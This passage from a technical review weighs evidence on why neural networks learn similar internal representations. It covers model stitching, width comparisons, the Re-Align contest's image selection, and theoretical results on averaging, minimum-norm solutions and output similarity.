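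The results also depended on muP. With the older scaling, wider networks learnt more slowly, and their internal geometry matched the task less well. A full universal-features explanation would therefore have to specify how the networks learn, as well as their data and task.

### Joining halves of two networks

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the early layers of network B and the later layers of network A, freezes both, and trains a simple layer to connect them. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of A. A low penalty means B's early layers supply the information that A's later layers use.

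In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to compare two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network solves the task with its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks are alike, as Tolstoy wrote of happy families. They stitched pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds, including ResNet-18s at half, normal and double width. Replacing one network's early layers with the other's raised the error by at most about three percentage points, wherever they made the cut. Early layers from an untrained network raised the error much more, so the connecting layer was not simply learning the task.

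They then stitched between ResNet-18s with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the normal width. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but early layers from a narrower network did not improve a wider one. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was 0.7 to 0.9, but CKA does not measure which network has the better representation.

This is good evidence that wide networks contain what narrow ones use, but both explanations predict that. Stitching also can't detect features that only one of the networks has, because the connecting layer can discard them. This is a serious limitation for studying what extra width adds, though Bansal and colleagues regard it as an advantage. In their example, adding 1,000 random, useless units to a layer would lower its CKA with other networks but leave its stitching penalty unchanged.

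In another experiment, which bears more directly on the dispute, Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects and stitched its early layers to a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The first half of its layers worked about as well as the ten-class network's own. The animal–object network had evidently learnt more than its task required, in a form that another network could use. This supports the idea that the images determine many early features. A much narrower network might have kept only the animal–object distinction, but they did not vary width in this test.

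A low stitching penalty can also be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could often accept input from a much later layer of another network and still reach high accuracy. They suggest that the connecting layer may find a representation that gives the right answer but differs from what the receiving layers normally get. Successful stitching therefore shows that two representations are compatible, but not necessarily that they are similar.

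### Newer comparisons across widths

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) also suggests that narrow networks vary more than wide ones. It trained small models on artificial languages and measured how strongly their representations reflected each item and the class it belonged to. At width 8, two runs on the same language typically differed by 0.70 in the effect of the item and 0.73 in the effect of the class. At width 32, the differences were 0.16 and 0.15. The paper attributes the variation to the different ways a model can distribute information when capacity is limited. Limited capacity made these models less alike, contrary to the capacity-limit explanation. But the widths are tiny, and two models could reflect items and classes equally strongly while using quite different features.

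Results from larger models are harder to interpret because researchers rarely retrain these models at several widths. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports consistently high CKA between corresponding layers of a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a wider version, but it used only 100 images per comparison. With that few images, even unrelated representations would have a CKA of 0.88 if they had 768 independent units, and 0.33 if their effective dimension were only 50. The high scores could reflect real similarity, but uncorrected CKA on so few images is weak evidence of it.

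In a preregistered test, *From Plato to Aristotle* instead removed width differences from the measurement by reducing all its models' representations to 128 principal components before comparing them. It concluded that width did not drive the trend under study. This rules out a simple artefact of layer size, but it does not remove the effect of width on what the models learned, because they were trained at different widths.

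### Differences between networks of the same size

Networks of equal capacity can show different levels of agreement on the same task, which suggests that capacity alone does not determine similarity. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared two-layer transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which read a sequence one step at a time. The models had matched capacity and were trained on five artificial tasks, with eight seeds each. On a task involving nested brackets, an agreement index that accounts for variation between seeds was 0.90 between LSTMs and GRUs, but 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks.

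Architecture therefore mattered even with capacity held roughly constant. Part of the gap may be due to performance, because the recurrent networks did much better than the transformers under the training settings used. The paper also found moderate CKA between architectures when all the models performed near chance. These models can't have shared a successful solution, so their similarity must have come from the data or from shared heuristics. Similarity between very narrow networks in a width sweep could have the same causes.

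Training history can matter too. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) gave pairs of identical networks the same starting weights and trained them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One network in each pair learnt the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learnt 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Mutlu measured the remaining difference as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers.

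In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on average (a CKA of about 0.86). The difference did not fade with more training, and was 0.190 in a separate set of five pairs after 50,000 further updates. It also did not depend on learning separate sets of digits, since networks that saw all ten digits upright and then rotated, or the reverse, differed by 0.162.

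The two networks contained almost the same information about the digits. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on their frozen activations with 500 examples per digit, accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points. Replacing the ReLU units with a variant that passes on a weak signal for negative inputs reduced the difference from 0.155 to 0.115 after 50,000 updates. The difference fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

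A CKA of 0.86 is still high, so the two networks shared most of their strong structure. The remaining difference shows that a network's size, final data and task do not fully determine its representation. These networks had about 420,000 parameters for a very easy task, so they probably had plenty of spare capacity. The capacity-limit explanation predicts that history would have less effect in narrower networks, which have less room to keep features from earlier training, but Mutlu tested only one width.

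## What the shared part contains: tests that change the inputs

Width sweeps change the networks and keep the test inputs fixed. Researchers can also compare the same networks on different inputs, which helps show whether a high CKA comes from shared detail or only from shared knowledge of the categories.

### Separating categories from individual images

The winning entry in Re-Align's Red Team track came from the team whose small convolutional networks won the Blue Team track. It starts by splitting the matrix of activations, X, into two parts:

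X = M + W.

Each row of M is the average activation for that image's class, and each row of W is the image's deviation from that average. If H stands for centring, the centred Gram matrix is

K = H(MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ)H.

The first term compares class means and the last compares deviations. When the images come from many well-separated classes, the first term dominates K. Competent classifiers put the same images in the same classes, so they agree on most of K and get a high CKA. When all the images come from one class, every row of M is the same and centring turns it into zero. Every term containing M vanishes, which leaves only the differences between images of that class:

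K = HWWᵀH.

In the toy example with four inputs, cat's centred activation in network A is (2, 1), the sum of the animal mean (2, 0) and a deviation of (0, 1). In network B it is (3, 1), the sum of the animal mean (2, 2) and a deviation of (1, −1). Subtracting the class mean from each input's activation lowers the CKA between the two networks from 0.94 to 0.

Class means can also hide a lot of private variation. In the earlier example of two networks with ten shared directions and 100 weak private ones, CKA was 0.91. But if the shared directions separate the classes and the private ones separate images within a class, CKA on images from a single class would be zero, apart from chance similarity.

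This shows that CKA can be high without any shared detail. Real networks might also share the detail, in which case CKA would stay high on inputs from a single class.

### A thousand pictures of dogs

Re-Align let Red Team entrants choose their 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation images and ObjectNet, a set of object photographs. The score was 1 minus the mean CKA. The winners started with 6,250 photographs of 118 dog breeds and 7 kinds of wild canid, and used no other images. Their final 1,000 images scored 0.5544 (a mean CKA of about 0.45), the highest score among the 90 attempts Re-Align received.

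*Dogs aren’t Cars*, the winners' later abstract, says that restricting the images to dogs "removes the categorical signal entirely". However, the winners did not simply take 1,000 dog pictures. They also optimised the selection for disagreement:

1. They ran the candidates through 25 models and kept the 5,000 images on which these models diverged most.
2. They started with the 200 most divisive images and repeatedly added the one that lowered mean CKA most.
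3. They tried 200,000 random swaps with simulated annealing, followed by a search for single swaps that helped.

The effect of using a single category is unknown without a score for 1,000 randomly chosen dog pictures, though a rival entry suggests it may be small. Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* searched both image collections without restricting the category. It rated each image by how differently the models represented it, then penalised images that caused the same pattern of disagreement as ones already chosen.

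| Images | Selection method | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and wild canids | Optimised on 25 models | 0.446 |
| Dogs and wild canids | Optimised on 11 models | 0.453 |
| 700 from ObjectNet, 300 from ImageNet | Disagreement, with a learnt measure of variety | 0.455 |
| No category restriction | Disagreement, with a simpler measure of variety | 0.490 |
| No category restriction | Disagreement only | 0.522 |

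The best unrestricted set came within 0.01 of the best dog set, so low similarity doesn't require images from a single category. The class-mean argument may still be correct, because images chosen for disagreement could also come from classes that the models separate poorly.

Testing on dog pictures also didn't remove all category knowledge. The pictures came from up to 125 ImageNet classes, which most of the models had probably learnt to tell apart, and each breed has its own mean representation. Some of the remaining similarity may therefore reflect shared knowledge of breeds. Chance may also account for some of it, because the contest used ordinary CKA. With 1,000 images, the null baseline is 0.09 for an effective dimension of 100 and 0.33 for 500. Removing the strongest contrasts between categories probably raises the effective dimension, which raises the baseline.

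The result is evidence against the strong version of universal features, which holds that good networks agree on the details of individual images. The winners attribute the disagreement to architecture. They suggest that convolutional networks organise dogs by texture and background, transformers by pose and outline, and models trained with captions by the scene, but they did not test this on their dog pictures.

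Comparing small and large networks on the dog pictures would be a better test of the capacity explanation. If small networks have no room for private features, they should remain unusually similar within one category. If they are no more similar than large networks on these pictures, the similarity among small networks in the Blue Team set may have come mainly from representing categories alike. The team had the models and images for both contests, so this test would take little extra work.

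### Categories and images in networks that differ only in seed

In an older experiment, reported in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The networks therefore shared an architecture, and the test images were not optimised. All ten networks had an accuracy between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each network, the researchers measured the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. They scored the similarity of two networks as the squared correlation between their lists of distances.

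In the final layer, the score was 0.44 for individual images but 0.88 for the ten class averages. Averaging alone could make networks look more alike, so Mehrer and colleagues also averaged random groups of images. These averages agreed less well than the class averages, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 0.81. The main analysis used correlation distance, which ignores the overall strength of the activations. With Euclidean distance, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.74 and 0.95.

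This result is better evidence than the dog pictures that networks agree more about categories than about individual images. It fits the capacity-limit explanation, as does Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two CIFAR-10 networks shared roughly ten dimensions. But the experiment did not vary width, so it doesn't show that spare capacity causes the differences.

Coarse universal features would produce the same pattern. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that models of different modalities, such as images and text, share coarse structure but not a common global organisation. They agree on coarse structure almost as much as two models of the same modality do. Limited capacity alone could not give an image model and a text model the same categories. Their data or training would also need to have something in common that makes those categories useful to both.

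### Training objectives and other image collections

If networks share general features, pairs of networks that are similar on one set of images should also be similar on others. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* with 64 vision models and 23 image collections, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical images. They computed CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each collection, then correlated the results between collections. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs that were relatively similar on one collection tended to be relatively similar on another, with many exceptions.

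The training objective mattered most. Some models learnt from labels, some from captions, and others from images alone (self-supervised learning), for example by filling in hidden parts. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models and least consistent between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, so the features work less well on images without those categories.

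The pattern held with six reference models (a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives). The experiments could not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data, because none of the caption-trained models was trained on ImageNet alone.

The result is evidence against the version of universal features in which every good network finds the same features regardless of its objective, but it is compatible with a version in which the objective helps determine the features. The study also found that model size had only a minor effect. This is weak evidence against capacity limits, because the study measured whether similarities between models carry over from one collection to another, not whether small models are more alike. Models can be less alike and still have more consistent similarities, as the self-supervised models did compared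 with the caption-trained ones.

Many pairs of models performed well on ImageNet despite having quite different representations. On collections with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, accurate models tended to have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied objects and backgrounds allow several successful strategies, while telling similar flowers apart requires particular features. At least on ImageNet, this is evidence against the claim by Huh and colleagues that models' representations converge as the models become more capable.

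Four convolutional designs had more consistent similarities when trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, than when trained on ImageNet. This may be a problem for the claim that broader training leaves fewer workable representations, because the narrower data may have allowed fewer alternatives. But four networks form only six pairs, too few for a firm conclusion.

The study also complicates the class-mean argument. Label-trained models were highly similar on photographs of cat and dog breeds but not on ImageNet, which has far more categories. Class means raise CKA only if both networks arrange them the same way, and a few strong contrasts make this easier. Cats versus dogs could be one such contrast, whereas the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can differ in hundreds of directions. This would also explain why the mixed set of models in Re-Align's contest scored much higher on ten obviously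 different classes than on the hidden images. The number of categories therefore seems to matter less than whether a few strong contrasts dominate.

### Unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained from different seeds using three kinds of matching, each stricter than the last:

- *Linear matching* allows any linear map between the two networks' units.
- *Procrustes matching* allows only rotations and reflections.
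- *Permutation matching* allows only the pairing of individual units.

The score was the correlation between the activations after matching. Linear matching did only slightly better than Procrustes matching, so a shared geometry accounted for most of what one network's activations could predict about the other's. Permutation matching scored lower. All three scores were highest in the early layers and fell with depth.

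The experimenters then showed the networks 17 kinds of altered or unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The early layers agreed about as much as they did on ordinary photographs, but the deeper layers agreed less. The deeper layers also agreed less on the kinds of images that the networks classified less accurately.

The early layers are evidence for universal features, since what they share seems to apply to almost any image. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers despite learning different categories. The deeper layers are evidence against the idea that networks converge on a general model of the visual world, because such a model should work for a sketch of a dog as well as for a photograph.

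The class-mean argument offers one reason why agreement falls along with accuracy. When a network cannot recognise the objects, its class means probably move closer together, so the deviations of individual images from those means affect agreement more. These deviations may already have differed between the networks on ordinary photographs, where the class means obscured the difference.

### Agreement early in training

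Almost all of the eventual agreement in these networks appeared within the first epoch. Kapoor and colleagues also compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones, in case networks at the same stage of training were merely passing through the same temporary states. Most of the alignment again appeared in the first epoch.

The same timing appears in self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels. Early agreement therefore does not require category labels, although a network can still learn to group similar objects without them.

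Language models showed a similar pattern. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, agreement between seeds peaked after about 8 to 10 billion word fragments of training text, then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.

Early agreement between networks is a problem for both explanations to the extent that they attribute similarity to the finished solution. If limited capacity forced networks into the only solution that fits, they should become more alike as they approach it. They should also become more alike if only a few representations allow high performance, as Huh and colleagues argue. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the agreement to the inputs and the architecture instead, but acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes.

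Mehrer and colleagues found that their networks became less alike as training continued and accuracy improved. This would make sense if networks with spare capacity learn common features first and then add features that other networks don't share, as in the capacity-limit explanation.

### Problems that language models fail

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Usama and Chang (2026), tested whether language models agree more on problems they can solve. The study covered 800 problems from four benchmarks and 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main analysis used the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. In that analysis, a problem counted as hard if at most four models solved it and easy if at least ten did.

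Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). If models converged because they had found the correct way to represent a problem, both measures should have been higher on the easy ones.

The overall figures hide large differences between the benchmarks:

| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
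|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Completing everyday descriptions | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |
| All four together | +0.067 |

The four separate differences average only about 0.02. The class-mean argument suggests why the combined figure could be larger. Mathematics problems and everyday descriptions look very different as text, so each benchmark acts as a category. If the hard and easy groups contain different mixtures of benchmarks, that alone could make their CKA differ.

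Usama and Chang suggest that the exception arises because arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They note that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. It resembles the contravariance principle, which can be used to support both the capacity-limit and universal-feature explanations.

They explain the results on the other benchmarks by attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier words. In the six models they examined, attention was more spread out on problems that few models solved. Spread-out attention would give each model something like an average of the text, which depends less on what that model has learnt. The evidence is a moderate correlation (about 0.4 to 0.5 in size), which doesn't show that attention causes the similarity.

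The findings on science and misconceptions weaken the claim that models become similar by representing reality correctly. They don't rule out universal features that models use to read the text rather than to solve the problem. Usama and Chang report results that support this distinction. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a simple classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. The 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they report elsewhere for deep layers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

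Capacity limits don't explain the results on hard problems well either. When models fail a problem, they have no common solution that limited capacity could force on them. Adding the two largest models also left the difference between hard and easy problems nearly unchanged, at 0.062. However, if that comparison covered all 16 models, 91 of its 120 pairs were the same as before, so it provides little evidence about large models on their own.

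### Why untrained networks can look alike

The surveys of existing models showed that untrained versions of these language models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than the trained ones (0.612). The 0.612 is well below the 0.83 to 0.90 for easy and hard problems, probably because the two analyses averaged over different layers, so the 0.864 should not be compared with the 0.897 for hard problems.

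Similarity between untrained networks can come from their inputs, but not from shared learnt features or the demands of a task. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found a CKA of 0.99 between two ResNets with random weights, higher than between a trained ResNet and the same network after further training on similar images. Random networks give similar activations to similar images, so two of them can agree because both preserve the similarities already present in the images. Adjusting for these similarities lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, well below the trained pair's.

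Two trained networks can also inherit some of their agreement from the inputs in this way. But training can increase agreement, so the untrained language models do not show that it generally makes networks less alike. In the convolutional networks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. Most of the agreement in the deeper layers therefore came from training, even though it appeared early. Their measure used only the central position of each channel and required the activations themselves to match after a rotation, so it may detect less of the similarity that random networks inherit from their inputs.

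## Mathematical results on width and similarity

Theory gives reasons why two networks could become either more or less similar as width increases. A wide layer averages over many units, which can make the networks alike, but it also has more ways to compute the same function, which can let them differ.

### Agreement through averaging

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, model the units of a trained layer as random draws from a common distribution. Each draw is one unit's list of incoming weights, w. Training from another seed gives different draws from the same distribution. For a layer of d units with nonlinear response φ, scaled so that its activations stay the same size at every width, the Gram matrix entry for inputs x and x′ (before centring) is

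k(x, x′) = (1/d) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′).

Each entry of a layer's Gram matrix is an average over units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as the layer gets wider. For example, if ReLU units have weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected entry for two perpendicular inputs of length 1 is 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The actual entry is typically off by 0.059 with 64 units and by 0.015 with 1,024. Two wide layers drawn independently therefore have almost the same Gram matrix, even though they have no units in common.

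Layers with the same Gram matrix can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Guth and colleagues proved that the error left after the best rotation shrinks as width grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. Pairing individual units also works better as width grows, but it improves much more slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. This may be why rotations matched convolutional networks so much better than one-to-one pairings did.

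The averaging argument needs a further assumption for deeper layers. Each network's second layer reads randomly rotated activations, so weights drawn independently of that rotation would compute different things in different networks. The rainbow model of Guth and colleagues assumes that each layer's weights rotate with the activations they read. The two rotations cancel, so the argument applies again at every layer.

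The model assumes that all seeds lead to the same distribution of weights, which is close to the point on which the two explanations differ. Averaging turns a shared distribution into shared representations, but it does not explain why training would produce a shared distribution. Limited capacity can't be the reason in very wide networks, so the cause would have to be the data, the task or the training method.

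The model also assumes that the units in a layer are independent, given the previous layers. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) relies on a result that supports this assumption for infinitely wide networks trained with muP-style scaling. In these networks, the Gram matrices follow the same path through training for every random seed, and the units become statistically independent. Guth and colleagues caution that independence may fail if training continues indefinitely, because gradient descent can then arrange the units more efficiently than random sampling.

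### The rainbow model in trained networks

To test for convergence, Guth and colleagues trained networks whose widths varied by a factor of 64. They rotated each network's activations to fit those of a wide reference network as closely as possible, then measured

relative error = average of ‖Aφ₁(x) − φ₂(x)‖² / average of ‖φ₂(x)‖²,

where φ₁ is the network's representation, φ₂ is the reference network's and A is the rotation. They chose A using training images and measured the error on test images, so overfitting could not explain a low error.

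The first networks were scattering networks, which apply fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine channels. With seven hidden layers, they classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The error fell in every layer as width increased.

The results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet were less clear. The error fell with width in most layers, but more slowly in the last few. Even at the greatest width, the error in those layers was about as large as the activations. If both networks' activations have the same overall size, the relative error is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for no match, so a value near 1 is only halfway between the two. Guth and colleagues expect these layers to converge too in still wider networks, but they did not observe this.

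The relative error is a stricter test than CKA. In these networks, the strength of the mth principal component fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. With 1,000 such components, the first ten account for 39% of the variance but 94% of the sum of squared strengths, which determines the size of a Gram matrix. Two networks that agree on little more than the first ten components could therefore have a high CKA but a large relative error.

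The strongest components had nearly the same strengths in narrow and wide scattering networks, but among the weaker components, strengths dropped off sooner in the narrow networks. Together with the falling error, this suggests that wider networks capture more of the same set of components, as the universal-features explanation predicts.

The ImageNet result is also hard to reconcile with a simple capacity-limit explanation. A harder task leaves less spare capacity, so networks of a given width should agree more, but the last layers agreed poorly. This poor agreement fits the finding in muP width sweeps that harder tasks require wider networks before their representations stabilise. But the scattering networks and the ResNets also differ in architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of task difficulty.

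### Agreement without matching units

In another experiment, Guth and colleagues replaced the learnt weights of a scattering network with random ones, drawn from a normal distribution. They kept only the covariance of each layer's learnt weights, which records the directions that the weights favour and how strongly. The widest randomised network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier, compared with 92% for the original. Most comparable methods without learnt features score below 83%.

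Individual units were therefore largely replaceable, and most of what the network had learnt was in the statistics of the whole population. Two wide networks of this kind can have almost identical Gram matrices even if no unit in one has a counterpart in the other. Their strong directions match, so they have universal features if a feature is defined as a strong direction, but not necessarily if it is defined as a unit.

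The normal distribution was a poor model of networks trained on ImageNet at the usual widths. Guth and colleagues connect this to reports that some units in these networks specialise in recognisable concepts. Averaging may therefore explain less of the agreement on harder tasks, where particular units seem to matter more.

Averaging can also make networks' representations similar before training. The model's assumptions hold for random initial weights, so two untrained networks converge to the same Gram matrix as they get wider. This similarity can persist through training in what Simon and colleagues call the "lazy" infinite-width limit, where the hidden representations hardly change but many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

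Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) show in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* that similarity can be misleading in the lazy case. They analysed wide two-layer linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Networks trained on different tasks had dissimilar representations if their initial weights were small, but similar ones if their initial weights were large (the lazy case). The lazy networks were similar because neither had formed a representation specific to its task.

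### One function with two Gram matrices

Averaging gives wide networks similar representations if their units come from the same distribution, but networks can compute the same function without meeting this condition. Theiss and colleagues show that a broad class of weight changes preserves a network's function and affects its hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For example, tripling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three rescales its feature without changing the network's function.

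These changes alter the Gram matrix because it is a sum with one term per unit:

K = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ lists unit j's centred activations over the inputs. Duplicating or enlarging a unit gives its term more weight.

Suppose two ReLU networks, C and D, receive two numbers for each input. The first is 1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle, and the second is 1 for a small thing and −1 for a large one. Both networks output 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles:

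- Network C has two identical units that detect animals, each with an outgoing weight of ½.
- Network D has one unit that detects animals, with an outgoing weight of 1. Its other unit detects small things, with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.

| Input | Output of both | C's activations | Cat's row in C's Gram matrix | D's activations | Cat's row in D's Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
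| cat | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 3) | 2.5 |
| dog | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | −2 |
| car | 0 | (0, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 3) | 2 |
| truck | 0 | (0, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 0) | −2.5 |

Network C represents cat and dog identically, while network D represents cat as much more like car than like dog. Their CKA is 0.11, although the two networks give the same output for every input. If the incoming weight of D's second unit is s, the CKA is 1/√(1 + s⁴), which is 0.71 for s = 1 and 0.01 for s = 10.

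Making a network wider expands the range of similarity scores it can attain, up to a limit. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues also proved that this limit depends on the test inputs and the reference used for comparison, but not on the function the network computes. A network can be made to resemble one that does something entirely different by adding copies of the other network's units, greatly enlarging their activations, and setting their outgoing weights to zero.

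The width that guarantees the full range can be thousands of units more than the minimum, but a single strong unit can change the score a lot, as network D illustrates. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks may have more freedom because one layer can compensate for changes in another.

### Minimum norm

This freedom largely disappears if the network has the smallest possible sum of squared weights for its function. A ReLU unit whose incoming weights have length u and whose outgoing weight is v adds u² + v² to that sum, but its contribution to the output depends on the product uv = β. For a fixed β, u² + v² is smallest when u and v both equal √β. Since the unit's activations grow in proportion to u, its term in the Gram matrix is then proportional to u², which is β.

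In the example, the squared weights sum to 2.5 in network C and 11 in network D. The smallest possible sum for the function they both compute is 2. Network C reaches this minimum by balancing the incoming and outgoing weights of its two units, and network D by setting the incoming weight of its unused unit to zero. Cat's row then becomes 0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 in both networks, and their CKA rises from 0.11 to 1.

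The Gram matrix is unique only under a further condition, because ReLU units can face either way. A ReLU unit's response is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, so two units that face opposite ways across the same boundary have the same absolute-value part and differ only in the linear part. If the linear parts of several units can cancel, turning those units around can leave the network's function and cost unchanged but may change its Gram matrix. Theiss and colleagues prove that the Gram matrix is unique if no such cancellation is possible.

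All six of their two-unit solutions to XOR meet this minimum-norm condition, but the two families have different Gram matrices because they compute different functions that both solve the task. Minimum norm ensures that networks computing the same function have the same Gram matrix, but it doesn't ensure that networks solving the same task compute the same function.

### The earlier result for linear networks

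Braun and colleagues had already proved similar results for two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix T, replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because T and T⁻¹ cancel. The hidden representation becomes TW₁x, and its Gram matrix generally changes unless T is a rotation or reflection. To show how much freedom this gives, they arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any outputs.

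Two quantities that a network might minimise are the sum of squared weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², and the same sum with the incoming weights replaced by the activations they produce on the training inputs X, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Minimising either quantity leaves only one possible Gram matrix for the training inputs, but the two matrices generally differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different Gram matrices if each minimises a different one of these quantities.

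Robustness to noise can act as such a cost. Small random errors in W₁ and W₂, suitably scaled, increase the expected loss by an amount proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². The networks most robust to weight noise therefore minimise the second cost. Noise in the inputs instead increases the expected loss by an amount proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². This depends only on the overall function, so it can't favour one representation of that function over another. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the representation either.

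Braun and colleagues tested these ideas in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST from eight random starting points. They added, duplicated or rescaled units without changing the functions the networks computed, so test error without noise stayed the same. With noise in the weights, error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals, though less so when units were duplicated, because averaging over copies reduces noise. Pressure for robustness could therefore make networks more alike, but an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

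### Similar outputs with different representations

Real networks trained from different seeds don't compute exactly the same function. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied whether nearly identical outputs are enough to make representations similar. They considered models that give label y for input x the probability

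p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the model's final representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. Many image classifiers and language models have this form.

If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, their final representations are usually related by an invertible linear map. The reason is that

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

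Each label y, compared with a fixed label y₀, gives one linear equation for f(x). With enough different labels, the equations determine f(x) up to a linear map. This requires more labels than dimensions, which is common in language models but often isn't the case in image classifiers. The linear map can stretch the representation unevenly, so identical outputs don't guarantee a high CKA.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. For example, suppose two models have a two-dimensional final layer and place four classes at the points of a compass. One puts cat in the north, dog in the east, truck in the south and car in the west, and the other swaps dog and truck. In both, f(x)·g(y) is 10 for the correct label, 0 for the labels on either side and −10 for the opposite one.

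Both models give the correct label a probability above 99.99%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, is below 0.001. But no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, and their CKA is 0.5. For a cat, the models assign the lowest probability to different wrong labels, but this barely affects the KL divergence because all the wrong labels have tiny probabilities. When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation with the same kind of construction, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at or below 0.001.

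Something similar happened with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. Test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1, so they performed equally well without having near-identical outputs. The two-dimensional layer probably contributed as well, because it lets each of the ten classes be close to only a few others. With at least nine dimensions, all ten classes can be equally far apart, and swapping them is then only a rotation or reflection, so extra width could remove this source of disagreement.

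### A small width experiment

Nielsen and colleagues also varied width directly. They trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. The hidden layers had 16 to 256 units, and they ran each setting with 20 seeds. The final representation always had two dimensions, so the chance effect of width on CKA was not a concern.

Wider networks had more similar final representations, and the similarity varied less between pairs. Their outputs were also closer, as measured by a new distance that compares log-probabilities so that differences in the probabilities of very unlikely labels still count. Nielsen and colleagues kept only networks with over 90% accuracy, which excluded more narrow networks than wide ones. This probably made the narrow networks look more alike, so the true trend may be stronger.

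The result agrees with the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, but the task is tiny. The final representation also has only two dimensions, which leaves little room for features unique to one network, so the experiment doesn't show what the extra hidden units learnt.

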